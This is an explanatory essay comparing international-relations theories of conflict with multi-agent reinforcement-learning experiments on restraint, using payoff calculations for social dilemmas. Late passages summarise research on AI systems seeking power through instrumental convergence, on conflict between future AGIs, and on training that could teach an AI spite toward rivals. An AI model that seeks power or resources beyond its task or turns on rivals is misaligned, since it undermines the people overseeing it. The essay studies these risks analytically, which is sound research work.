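# Social motives and environmental structure as causes of restraint among learning agents

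## Two explanations of conflict and the games that test them

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes an action, receives a number as its reward, and gradually learns to repeat the actions that have brought it more reward. Researchers often put several agents into one simulated world and let each learn to collect as much reward as it can for itself. These agents often attack each other over food, strip a shared resource until nothing grows back, or leave others to maintain a common good. Restraint means refraining from such behavior when it would increase the agent's own reward in the short run.

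Experimenters have restored restraint in two ways. Some changed the agents' motives, meaning what training rewards them for. For example, an agent might lose reward whenever it has more than its neighbours. Others left every agent selfish and changed their surroundings, meaning how scarce the resource is, how many agents share it, what they can see and do, and what rules bind them. Both approaches have worked at least some of the time, so it is not obvious whether motives or surroundings explain why learning agents fight or hold back.

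Scholars of international relations have argued over the same question about states for decades, and their positions are sharp enough to use as hypotheses.

### Human nature or anarchy

The older explanation attributes conflict to human nature. Hans Morgenthau, the leading traditional realist, described statesmen as always striving for more power, and *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (Waltz, 1988) reports that he treated power as an end in itself. *The Rousseauian roots of neorealism* (Clarkson, 2025) gives the conventional reading of this school, that humans are born with an *animus dominandi*, or drive to dominate, but adds that later scholars, including some structural realists, have qualified or rejected that reading. The explanation is appealing because it accounts for all the competition with a single assumption.

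Kenneth Waltz, the founder of structural realism (also called neorealism), thought that an unvarying human nature could not explain why people are aggressive in some circumstances and peaceable in others. Clarkson traces the objection to Rousseau, who answered Hobbes that if enmity were part of our constitution, a man who found another asleep would feel an impulse to kill him. Waltz granted that Hobbes and Morgenthau both saw conflict as partly a product of the situation, but he thought they were wrong to suppose that pride, lust and the quest for glory would sustain it even if the situation did not. An experiment could test this, at least on a small scale, by changing the situation while keeping the motives the same and seeing whether the fighting stops.

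Waltz's own theory rests on two assumptions, which Mearsheimer sets out in *Reckless States and Realism*. The first is that states are the key actors and live in anarchy, meaning that no higher authority enforces agreements between them. The second is that their primary motive is to survive. Waltz deduces that states will care greatly about their place in the balance of power and will try to be somewhat stronger than their likely rivals. Competition eliminates actors that neglect their own preservation, and socialisation leads the rest to copy whatever works for the strong. As Clarkson reads him, Waltz therefore thinks the situation can shape actors' motives as well as limit their options. Waltz also applied his reasoning to units in anarchy of any kind, "be they people, corporations, states, or whatever", which is the main reason to consider learning agents here.

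The security dilemma is the mechanism that turns anarchy into conflict. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defined it as a situation in which many of the means a state uses to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do that could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whatever the British intended. In 1799 the French government wanted only to keep what the Revolution had already won, but it went on the offensive because it believed that nothing else would protect France. According to Clarkson, realists of different persuasions agree on four conditions for the dilemma: anarchy, the capability to attack, a desire to survive, and uncertainty about what others intend.

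John Herz, who coined the term, had described it more starkly, as a choice between attacking first and risking destruction. Clarkson points out that Herz also thought most people feel pity for the suffering of others. That pity makes the choice a dilemma in the ordinary sense of the word. So the original account already included actors with a social motive, but Herz did not expect that motive to save them.

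The effects of anarchy vary, though, and Jervis spent most of his article on what makes cooperation more likely under it. A state that can absorb a betrayal can afford to wait and see. This is why Britain, an island, took a relaxed view of disturbances on the Continent after the Napoleonic Wars, while Austria, with strong powers on all sides, did not. Where defending is easier than attacking, several states can make themselves safe at once. If the defence has enough of an advantage and the states are roughly equal in size, aggression becomes almost impossible and anarchy itself "relatively unimportant". These are all features of the surroundings, but Jervis also listed a change of motive. If each side comes to value the other's well-being, it benefits from mutual cooperation both directly and through the satisfaction of seeing the other prosper. Experimenters later tried both kinds of change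 with learning agents.

### Wendt's reply

In *Anarchy is what States Make of it*, Wendt (1992) accepted for the sake of argument that states compete in a self-help world, where each looks after its own security, but denied that anarchy explains this. British missiles mean something different to the United States than Soviet missiles did, and American military power means something different to Canada than to Cuba, although Canada and Cuba occupy similar structural positions. Waltz's definition of structure includes only anarchy and the distribution of capabilities, so it does not distinguish friends from enemies. Wendt concluded that the definition must also include the identities and interests that actors acquire by dealing with one another. Scholars call this position constructivism.

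Wendt described three ways in which states might regard each other's security. In a competitive system, each state counts the other's gain as its own loss. In an individualistic system, each is indifferent to how the other fares. In a cooperative system, each treats the security of all as its own responsibility, and there is no self-help in any interesting sense. All three can exist under anarchy. He remarked in a note that a choice theorist might speak of "interdependent utilities". The idea carries over almost directly to reinforcement learning, where an agent's reward can give negative, zero or positive weight to the rewards of others.

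Wendt also found an inconsistency in Waltz. In his early book *Man, the State, and War*, Waltz called anarchy a permissive cause, meaning that wars occur because nothing prevents them, while the active cause is some predatory state. In his later work, anarchy seems to produce power politics by itself. In *Anarchy is what states make of it*, Fiammenghi describes how critics built on this inconsistency. They accused Waltz of deriving competition from anarchy only by tacitly assuming that states are bad and want to compete. If states with peaceful identities refused to compete, they argued, nobody would be forced to do anything. Fiammenghi is replying to Wendt, whose slogan he calls true in a trivial sense.

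The accusation has some force, but Wendt himself allowed the realists a possible reply. He accepted that only self-regarding actors might survive when states first meet. If so, it would hardly matter that their selfishness is a social product. The disagreement is then about whether actors with kinder motives can survive.

### What structural realism predicts

In its general form, structural realism holds that anarchy and the distribution of power produce conflict regardless of the actors' characters. Its defenders need not claim that war is constant. Mearsheimer notes that Waltz nowhere recommends war as a smart way to gain power and seems to have thought offensive wars a bad idea. In a later discussion of arms control, Jervis conceded that the framework does not specify when and where armed conflict will occur. He wrote that it does imply that nobody can eliminate the possibility of war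 without creating a world government.

The theory is firmer about character, holding that actors that want only safety will still compete for it and that good character offers no lasting protection. Waltz applied this to the spread of democracy after the Cold War, which he thought left anarchy among states unchanged. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Relevance of Realism* quotes him explaining that friendly states may later turn hostile, and that no state can rule this out while nothing stands above them all.

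The realist explanation would be damaged if conflict disappeared when only the actors' motives changed, while anarchy, scarcity, the means of attack and uncertainty about others all remained. The peace would also have to last after selfish actors arrive and after success begins to decide which actors remain, because a realist can accept that kind actors live in peace with one another while denying that they would survive. One peaceful group of agents would prove little, since a theory that does not predict when conflicts will happen is compatible with a period of peace. Peace under a new enforcer would prove nothing, because an authority that punishes aggressors changes the conditions the theory assumes, and Waltz accepted in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that a theory stops applying once its conditions have changed.

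Suppose an experiment changes only the surroundings, and selfish agents fight when food is scarce but leave each other alone when it is plentiful. This supports Waltz against Morgenthau, since the agents' motives stayed the same. But anarchy stayed the same too, so the result is also evidence against the view that anarchy alone produces conflict, and it fits Jervis best.

### How the agents learn

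A learning agent has a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) used a discount factor of 0.99 by default, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. Early in training, the agents acted at random. Over time the share of random moves fell to a tenth, and otherwise the agents took the action with the highest estimated value.

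When several agents share a world, the setting is a Markov game. It has a set of states, a partial view of the state for each player, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how their joint actions change the state, and a reward for each player. Experiments with these games can separate the two explanations far more cleanly than history can, because an experimenter can change the rewards and hold everything else fixed, or hold the rewards fixed and change the rest, and then run the game again.

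*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) divides an agent's reward into extrinsic reward, which comes from the game, and intrinsic reward, which the designer adds to give the agent a motive it would otherwise lack. For example, a reward of 1 for an apple is extrinsic, while a penalty for having more than others is intrinsic. Fines are extrinsic and belong to the rules of the game, so they count as part of the agent's surroundings rather than its motive, even though they reach the agent as a loss of reward.

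### Greed, fear and the social dilemma

A social dilemma is a game in which each player can gain by defecting although all do better if all cooperate. With two players and two choices there are four payoffs. R is the reward for mutual cooperation and P the punishment for mutual defection. A player who defects against a cooperator gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo and colleagues call a game a social dilemma when these inequalities hold:

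1. R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being the one who is exploited.
3. 2R > T + S, so steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. Either T > R, which is greed, or P > S, which is fear, or both.

Greed is the gain from exploiting a cooperator. Fear is the loss from cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too. Three classic games show the possible combinations of greed and fear.

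| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | no | yes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | yes | yes |

The Stag Hunt is the purest form of the security dilemma. In Rousseau's story, all the hunters prefer the stag to a rabbit, but a hunter who doubts that the others will cooperate goes after the rabbit, and then nobody gets the stag. Jervis thought that fear of being exploited was the strongest driver of the security dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players also have an offensive reason to defect, and if they meet only once, defection is the only rational choice.

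Greed and fear here are differences between payoffs, not character traits. A payoff depends on both the player's motive and its surroundings. T falls for a player that comes to care about its partner's losses, and it also falls if the rules limit what a defector can take.

In a Markov game, cooperation is a property of a whole policy rather than a single action, and it is usually a matter of degree. Leibo and colleagues therefore chose a measure of behaviour, such as aggressiveness, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperating, and those above the upper one count as defecting. They then paired trained policies from the two sets and averaged the rewards to get R, S, T and P. If these satisfy the inequalities, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

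### Reading a Schelling diagram

Four payoffs cannot describe a game with five players, so Hughes and colleagues use a Schelling diagram, which shows the choice facing one player. The horizontal axis gives the number of other players who cooperate. One curve shows the player's payoff if it cooperates, and the other shows its payoff if it defects. The player does better by defecting wherever the defection curve is higher.

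In the table's Prisoner's Dilemma, there is one other player, who either defects or cooperates. The cooperation curve rises from 0 to 3 and the defection curve from 1 to 4, so defection is better whatever the other player does. In the Stag Hunt, the cooperation curve rises from 0 to 4 and the defection curve from 1 to 3, so the curves cross. Defection is better if the other player defects, and cooperation is better if the other player cooperates. Fear is present when the defection curve is higher at the left end of the diagram, and greed when it is higher at the right end. The game is a dilemma only if the right end of the cooperation curve, where everybody cooperates, is higher than the left ends of both curves.

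Nobody can calculate these curves for a complicated world, so Hughes and colleagues estimated them by forcing agents into one role or the other. In one game, they prevented some agents from picking apples where few were left. In the other, they took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small reward for the group's success so that they would cooperate.

An intertemporal social dilemma is a social dilemma in which defection is the best choice over any sufficiently short horizon and the damage arrives later. The delay adds a difficulty unrelated to greed or fear, known as credit assignment, because the agent must connect a loss with something it did long before. An agent that fails at this may ruin a resource without in any sense choosing to.

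### Gathering, Harvest and Cleanup

Three games recur in this research. All take place on a two-dimensional grid, and in each, an agent receives a reward of 1 for every apple it collects.

Leibo and colleagues introduced Gathering, a game in which two players collect apples. When a player takes an apple, a new one appears in its place after a fixed number of frames. Experimenters can lengthen this delay to make apples scarce or shorten it to make them abundant. Each player can walk, turn, stand still or fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits remove the target for a set time, during which the shooter has the apples to itself. Firing earns nothing directly, so the only reason to do it is competition over apples. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. The beam-use rate measures aggression, with a low rate indicating restraint. It is the number of times an agent fires divided by the time in which both players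 are in the game.

In the version of Harvest that Hughes and colleagues used, five players share an orchard that they can destroy. The chance that a picked apple grows back at each step depends on how many other apples remain within two squares: 5 per cent with three or more, 2 per cent with two, 0.5 per cent with one, and zero with none. A patch that the players have picked clean therefore stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. Each player gains by picking quickly, but the group gains if everyone leaves some apples unpicked. The researchers measure restraint by sustainability, the average time at which agents collect their rewards. If the players strip the orchard at the start, that average is low.

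Cleanup reverses the task, because restraint takes work. Five players collect apples in a field supplied with water by a river some distance away. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in the river. Past a certain level none grow at all, and each episode begins just beyond that level. Somebody has to leave the field to clean the river while the others eat. Restraint in Cleanup means not free-riding, which Hughes and colleagues measure by counting the squares of waste that agents clean. A group can score well on this measure even if one or two members do all the cleaning, so the researchers also report equality, which equals 1 when all players earn the same and falls as the gaps widen.

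In Harvest and Cleanup, any player can also fine another with a beam. A fine takes 1 reward from the player who fires and 50 from the player who is hit, while a player who misses loses nothing. Nobody receives the 50, so each fine lowers the group's total reward by the value of 51 apples. The total can therefore be low even when the group is managing the apples well, so Hughes and colleagues report the number of apples eaten in Harvest separately. Beam use also can't be interpreted the same way in every game. Firing is the defection in Gathering, but in Harvest, firing at an overeater may protect the orchard, though it is still an attack on another player.

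The fine does not end anarchy in the realists' sense, because no authority issues it. Each player decides for itself whom to punish and pays to do so, which is close to what realists mean by self-help. The players' situation differs somewhat from the one Waltz describes, however, because the target of a fine cannot resist it or refuse to pay.

### Where the analogy with states is weak

Agents in these games cannot die. A player removed in Gathering comes back, and a fined player carries on with a lower score. The games therefore have no counterpart to Waltz's second assumption, that actors seek survival above all. Nor do they weed out actors that neglect survival, unless an experimenter adds a process of selection. Jervis would expect this to make the games milder than world politics, because actors that can survive a betrayal need not strike at the first ambiguous sign. Fighting in Gathering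 is poor evidence about fear for survival, and restraint may be easier to obtain there than between states that can destroy each other.

The agents form no alliances either. Gathering has only two players, and in Harvest and Cleanup nobody can make a promise or sign a treaty. This is a serious omission. Jervis considered the expectation of allies "almost a necessary condition" for states to be secure at the same time, since hardly any state can hold off several neighbours alone. The players also have equal powers, so the distribution of power, which is half of what Waltz means by structure, never varies. They cannot build up arms in advance, so there is no arms race. Only Herz's version of the security dilemma remains, in which a player may remove the other to avoid being removed first.

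Uncertainty about intentions is present only in a limited form. Leibo and colleagues made their agents learn independently, each treating the other as part of a changing environment, so no agent reasons about what its rival believes or plans to do next. An agent that fires first has learned that doing so tends to bring more reward, which is quite different from a government arming because it suspects its neighbour. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this by limiting their model to cooperation that arises by habit and excluding conscious deliberation.

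## Which conflicts a change of motive can remove in theory

A payoff reflects both motive and surroundings, so the effect of changing motive alone can be calculated. The Prisoner's Dilemma used above, with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, is enough for most of these calculations. Two selfish players who meet once both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

### How much concern for others is enough

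Suppose each player keeps a share s of what it earns and passes the remaining 1 − s to the other. If the other player cooperates, a cooperator still ends up with 3, because both players earn 3 and pass each other the same amount. A defector earns 4 but keeps only 4s, and receives nothing because its partner earned nothing. Cooperating is therefore better when 3 > 4s, or s < 3/4. If the other player defects, a cooperator earns nothing but receives 4(1 − s), while a defector ends up with 1. Cooperating is better when 4(1 − s) > 1, which again means s < 3/4. Below that share, cooperation is dominant, meaning it is better whatever the other player does.

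Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) call this arrangement reward exchange. With n players, each divides what it gives away equally among the rest, so player i ends up with

r′ᵢ = s·rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ

where r is what the game pays. The self-interest level of a game is the largest share of its own reward that each player can keep with cooperation still the better choice for all. In this Prisoner's Dilemma it is 3/4, the point at which the players become indifferent. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the level unchanged, as does adding a constant, so it does not depend on the size of the stakes.

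Willis and colleagues use the formula to describe a contract. The players agree on the shares before the game starts, and something must enforce the agreement, such as a court or a self-executing computer program. Under anarchy there is no court. The same formula can also describe a motive. An agent whose training reward gives weight s to its own earnings and 1 − s to its partner's will choose exactly as if it had signed the contract, and it needs no enforcer. Willis and colleagues are wary of such solutions because a self-interested agent may have no good reason to adopt the motive. The calculation here covers only what the motive would do once every agent had it, not whether kind agents last among selfish ones.

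If the temptation T rises from 4 to 5 and everything else stays the same, cooperating with a cooperator is better only when 3 > 5s. The limit on s therefore falls to 3/5, and each player must give up two fifths of its reward instead of a quarter.

Greed disappears when s is below (R − S)/(T − S), and fear disappears when s is below (T − P)/(T − S). The self-interest level is the smaller of these two limits.

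| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed gone below | Fear gone below | Self-interest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Larger temptation | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3/5 | 4/5 | 3/5 |
| Harsher exploitation | 3 | −1 | 4 | 1 | 4/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | no greed | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 | no fear | 2/3 |

Restraint requires more concern for the partner when being exploited is more painful, just as it does when exploiting is more profitable. This is another form of Jervis's point about vulnerable states, because a player that loses heavily when betrayed must care a good deal about its partner before it can safely choose restraint without knowing what the partner will do.

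The self-interest level also depends on the number of players. Suppose a defector gains 1, as before, and a cooperator's gift of 3 is split equally among all the other players. The level is then 3/(n + 2), which is 3/7 with five players and 1/4 with ten. With a hundred, each player could keep only about 3 per cent of its own reward. The level falls because each of the others gains less from one player's cooperation and so has less to give in return. Willis and colleagues also studied a ring in which each player's cooperation benefits a single neighbour. There, the level stays at 3/4 however large the ring becomes, provided each player has a stake only in the neighbour it can help, because no stake is wasted on players it doesn't affect.

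The amount of altruism needed to produce restraint depends on the environment, so the same mild concern for others can be ample in one game and useless in another. These figures are for games with a single choice, and games with many steps need a different method.

### Guilt, envy and the fear of being exploited

Sharing rewards is a generous motive. Many people seem to have a more grudging one, a dislike of unequal outcomes, and economists have a standard formula for it. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, write the utility of player i, who receives xᵢ, as

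Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ/(n − 1) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(n − 1) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The α term is the loss from having less than others, or envy, and the β term is the loss from having more, or guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. A player with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1, the player would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt think very implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 who is behind will give up a dollar to take 1.25 dollars away from the other player.

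In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players who make the same choice get equal payoffs, so R and P stay at 3 and 1. When only one defects, the payoffs differ by 4, so the defector's becomes 4 − 4β and the cooperator's becomes −4α. Greed disappears once 4 − 4β is no more than 3, which requires guilt (β) of at least 1/4. Fear remains, and it rises from 1 to 1 + 4α because envy (α) makes being exploited worse. A player who expects defection therefore has even more reason to defect. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing its choice alone.

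The next table shows how several motives change the same game. The equal-weight row gives each player half of the combined reward so that the rows are comparable.

| Motive of both players | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Equal weight on both rewards | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | no | no |
| Guilt of 1/2 and envy of 1/2 | 3 | −2 | 2 | 1 | no | yes |
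| Envy of 1/2 without guilt | 3 | −2 | 4 | 1 | yes | yes |

Inequity aversion with enough guilt turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation can sustain itself, but only if the players trust each other. With guilt and envy both at 1/2, a player should cooperate only if it thinks its partner is at least 3/4 likely to cooperate. Raising envy to 2 raises this threshold to 9/10, and within Fehr and Schmidt's limits it is always above 5/8. Calling both inequity aversion and equal reward sharing "social" hides the fact that only the first makes a player's best choice depend on what it expects its partner to do.

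The problem becomes severe in larger groups. Fehr and Schmidt analyse a public-goods game in which each dollar contributed returns a dollars to every member, where a is less than 1 but the group as a whole gains. A player with a + β below 1 never contributes. If there are k such players and k/(n − 1) is greater than a/2, nobody else contributes either, however much they dislike inequality. With four players and a = 0.4, one such player is enough to stop the other three from contributing. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73 per cent of the 1,042 subjects contributed nothing in the final round.

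The same envy becomes useful when players can punish each other. A cooperator who resents earning less than a free rider will pay to reduce the free rider's earnings, and if the others know this, they have a selfish reason to contribute. Fehr and Schmidt show that one such player can sustain full contributions from a group of otherwise selfish people, if punishing is cheap enough and the player's aversion to inequality is strong enough. With four players, a = 0.4 and envy of 2, that player needs guilt of at least 0.6 and must be able to take away a dollar for less than about 22 cents. In the experiment they cite, roughly 80 per cent of subjects contributed everything in the last round when they could punish, while the same people defected almost completely when they could not.

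The no-contribution equilibrium still exists in the game with punishment. Fehr and Schmidt think players will avoid it because full contribution is the obvious outcome to aim for. This is plausible for people in a laboratory, but it is an extra assumption. They conclude more broadly that the economic environment determines whether the fair or the selfish types control what everybody does. In a market where several sellers compete for one buyer, for instance, no seller can prevent an unequal result by refusing to sell, so even very fair-minded sellers undercut each other, just as selfish ones would.

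This makes it harder to credit restraint to motives alone. If envious agents cooperate because they can fine each other, their cooperation depends on both the envy and the fines. It also means that a trained agent's inequity aversion could be equally strong in two games but produce restraint in only one.

### Good intentions that nobody can see

A structural realist can accept all of this and reply that fear is what matters. The Stag Hunt, with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1, has fear but no greed. Let p be the chance that the other player attacks. Holding back has an expected payoff of 4(1 − p), since it yields nothing if the other player attacks. Attacking has an expected payoff of 3(1 − p) + p. The two are equal at p = 1/2, so a peaceful player attacks once it thinks the other player is more likely than not to attack.

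The danger here comes from what each player believes about its partner. If both become more peaceful but neither can see the change in the other, p and the danger stay the same. The threshold for attacking also depends on the environment. If holding back while the other attacks means ruin, so that S is −10 instead of 0, a peaceful player attacks once p exceeds 1/12. Different environments could therefore explain Jervis's contrast between Austria and Britain even if the two countries had the same intentions.

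In the ordinary Stag Hunt, a player that keeps less than 2/3 of its reward, or cares about its partner to the same degree, cooperates even when it is certain of being attacked. Because a player this altruistic does not need reassurance, the realist argument applies only to actors that want peace but limit what they will sacrifice for it, though this describes most states.

Even completely impartial players may attack out of fear. Suppose that, in the version with S = −10, both players care only about the combined reward, so that each receives half of it. If both hold back, each gets 4. If one attacks, the total is 3 − 10 = −7 and each gets −3.5. If both attack, each gets 1. An impartial player will therefore attack once the probability p that the other attacks exceeds 5/8, because holding back under attack would make the total worse. Altruism has raised the threshold from 1/12 to 5/8, which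 is a large gain in safety, but two actors with exactly the same goal could still fight because each expects the other to attack. Concern for others removes the fear completely only where holding back under attack does less harm overall than fighting back.

All these calculations take p as given. A rational player would infer p from its beliefs about the other's character, which can make the outcome much worse. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004), two players choose at the same time whether to acquire weapons, and each knows only its own propensity to arm. Almost every possible player would most like neither side to arm, but a small fraction would arm whatever the other did. Under some conditions, both players arm with certainty in the game's only equilibrium.

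A hypothetical population shows how so few aggressors could have this effect. Suppose 2 players in 100 always attack, and the other 98 are peaceful but differ in how much risk of being attacked they tolerate, spread evenly from none to 98 per cent. Those who tolerate less than a 2 per cent risk will attack because of the aggressors, which brings the total to 4 per cent. Players who tolerate less than 4 per cent then attack too, bringing the total to 6 per cent, and so on until everybody attacks. In the working-paper version of *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström call this a multiplier effect. It depends on having players at every level of risk tolerance. If all 98 peaceful players tolerated at least a 10 per cent risk, only the original 2 would attack. A change of motive can therefore break the chain if it makes the most nervous players calmer, but making calm players kinder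 would do nothing.

In support of the optimists, Baliga and Sjöström also find in the same article that if the chance of facing a committed aggressor is small enough, letting the players exchange messages beforehand creates an equilibrium in which an arms race almost never happens. The messages are not binding and have no direct effect on payoffs. The model still has no world government, and almost nobody's motives have changed. The players can now exchange information, which is a feature of their surroundings, and this can greatly change the outcome under anarchy.

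Where initial distrust is high, words may not be enough, since an aggressor can also say that it wants peace. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, examines risky gestures, such as a state cutting its forces first and leaving itself exposed for a time. Such a gesture reassures the other side if trustworthy actors will run greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. It has to be risky enough that an untrustworthy actor would not fake it, but safe enough that a trustworthy one would make it.

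Some realists doubt that states can find a gesture between those limits. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tests Kydd's model on people in a laboratory and reports strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. The participants did not risk annihilation, so the experiment is better evidence about how signals work than about whether frightened governments would send them. It still counts against the claim that benign actors must always assume the worst.

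### Why rational actors fight at all

The Stag Hunt leaves out bargaining. States that are about to fight can usually negotiate, and war is expensive, so it is puzzling that they do not settle. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each country 10. Fighting is worth 40 to each on average, so any division that gives both between 40 and 60 is at least as good for both as war.

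The political scientist James Fearon set out this puzzle in 1995 and gave three answers that do not require anyone to be irrational. Clifton builds a fuller list from them in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk. One of Fearon's answers is private information. If country A thinks that country B will probably give up without much of a fight, attacking may be A's best gamble, even though A could be wrong about B. B could correct the mistake by showing its strength, but doing so might also reveal a weakness.

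In Fearon's commitment explanation, war can occur even when neither country is mistaken. Suppose B is growing stronger and will have a four in five chance of winning a war next year. War would then be worth 70 to B and 10 to A, so B will leave A at most 30. A can get 40 by fighting now. B would gladly promise to demand less later, but nothing would make it keep that promise once it is strong. Anarchy therefore causes war here, as realists say it does, between two countries that want only territory and know everything about each other.

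Finally, the countries may be fighting because they cannot divide what they both want, such as a holy site. They could draw lots for it, but the loser would have no reason to honour the result unless it had committed itself in advance.

If each country values the other's share half as much as its own, fighting is worth 60 to each, counting half of what the other gets, and a country will accept any division that leaves it at least 20. The range of acceptable settlements grows from 40–60 to 20–80, which leaves more room for mistakes in bargaining. If each is instead spiteful and counts the other's losses as gains at the same rate, the range shrinks to about 47–53. Two countries that valued each other's shares as much as their own would have no reason to fight over the territory, because war destroys 20 whoever wins and neither would gain by bluffing about its strength.

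Clifton adds miscoordination, a cause that Fearon set aside. Each country might bind itself in advance to accept nothing less than 60, without knowing that the other has done the same. They then fight, even though an even split would have satisfied both before they made these commitments. The ability to make binding promises, which would have solved the problem of the rising power, causes this war.

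Altruists can miscoordinate too, although the result is often milder. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which the total reward is 6 if everybody cooperates, 7 if exactly two do, 5 if only one does and 0 if nobody does. Three players who care only about the total agree that one of them should not cooperate, but they have no basis in the game for choosing which one. If all three cooperate, or none do, the total falls below 7, and caring more about each other would not help.

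Clifton writes about conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), by which he means future systems capable enough to be parties to such disputes. There are reasons to expect them to do better than states. An AGI might let a rival inspect a copy of itself, which could settle questions about intentions that states have never been able to settle. Two AGIs might also build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. These measures would change what the systems know about each other and how their agreements are enforced, but not their motives.

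Clifton nevertheless thinks that great capability may not be enough to avoid conflict. Systems able to start a destructive conflict may appear before systems able to inspect each other or redesign themselves. A system that takes time to make itself transparent might fall behind a rival that does not. Some facts about a complex system, such as its willingness to fight, may be impossible to verify without a simulation that requires vast resources. Being better able to commit may also tempt an actor to make more threats, because others will believe them. Clifton reports no experiments with such systems, and he argues for what is possible without estimating how likely it is.

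The last item on Clifton's list is a motive, spite. A purely spiteful actor wants its rival's loss as an end in itself, so there may be no settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Weighting the other player's reward at −1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma has this effect, since R and P both become 0 and the players have nothing to gain from restraint. This weighting corresponds to Wendt's competitive system. Clifton considers pure spite unlikely but worries about weaker forms. If training rewards an AI system for beating its opponents instead of for doing well, the system may learn to sacrifice some of its own reward to hurt them.

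### Altruists who disagree

So far, concern for others has meant concern for their rewards. But even people who want nothing for themselves can come into conflict if they want different things for the world, and this may be true of factions fighting over a holy site.

Suppose two officials share a budget. One believes restoring forests matters most, and the other believes building hospitals does. Each can keep to an agreed plan or secretly divert money to her own cause. Each official's score is how much good she thinks has been done. She scores 3 if both keep to the plan, 1 if both divert money, 4 if only she does, and 0 if only the other does. The officials are in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though neither gains anything personally. Making them fonder of each other will not get them out of it, because neither one's personal welfare is at stake.

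To remove the dilemma, each altruist would have to give weight to the other's cause. Let w be the value one altruist places on a unit of what the other calls good. Keeping to the plan beats diverting when 3 + 3w > 4 if the partner keeps to it, and when 4w > 1 + w if the partner diverts. Both conditions give w > 1/3. This is the limit s < 3/4 in different units, and it depends on the environment in the same way. If T were 5, w would have to exceed 2/3. Altruists with a lot of common ground can therefore disagree about the rest without clashing, and how much common ground they need depends on how much either could achieve by diverting.

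Reward exchange cannot supply that common ground. Willis and colleagues list among its limitations that players need a currency they all value equally, and the officials have none. A hectare of forest is worth little to the official who wants to build the hospital. When agents disagree about what counts as good, a designer who tells each of them to "care about others" has not specified what they should care about. Both officials do prefer a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1, so they have good reason to look for a compromise they can enforce. But they then face the same problems of information and commitment that Fearon describes for selfish actors.

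The officials had causes that competed for the same money. Agents with unrelated goals can also come into conflict, because resources, freedom of action and power are useful for almost any final goal. Philosophers and AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. Harris and Suo explored it with reinforcement learning agents. According to their *Summary of the sequence*, two agents with unrelated final goals will tend to value opposed means, and the agents in their examples tended to compete unless somebody actively aligned their goals.

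The simplest of these experiments put two agents on a grid of nine squares. One stood for a human and learned first, and the other stood for a far faster AI and learned afterwards against the human's fixed policy. Harris and Suo drew many pairs of goals at random and measured how well each agent could do, on average, from every combination of positions. When the goals were unrelated, positions good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, with a correlation of about −0.5. The correlation between the goals themselves had to reach roughly 0.2 before the conflict over means disappeared on average. When the goals were identical, the human did best when the AI had the most room to move.

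Each goal rewarded combinations of both agents' positions, so each agent's reward depended on where the other stood. This makes the result less striking than it looks, even though the agents could not block or push each other. Agents whose rewards did not depend on each other's positions would have had less reason to compete. The AI also had an advantage because the human could not adapt to its behavior. The experiment shows that unrelated goals can produce competition, but it does not measure how often they do so in general.

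In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) formally analyzes the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. He concludes that the claim contains at least some truth but may predict little, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give. When they cannot be ranked, agents with different goals may prefer different options and have no reason to get in each other's way. In Gathering, however, both players want the same apples, and how much they fight over them depends heavily on how many there are.

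## Experiments that keep agents selfish and change their surroundings

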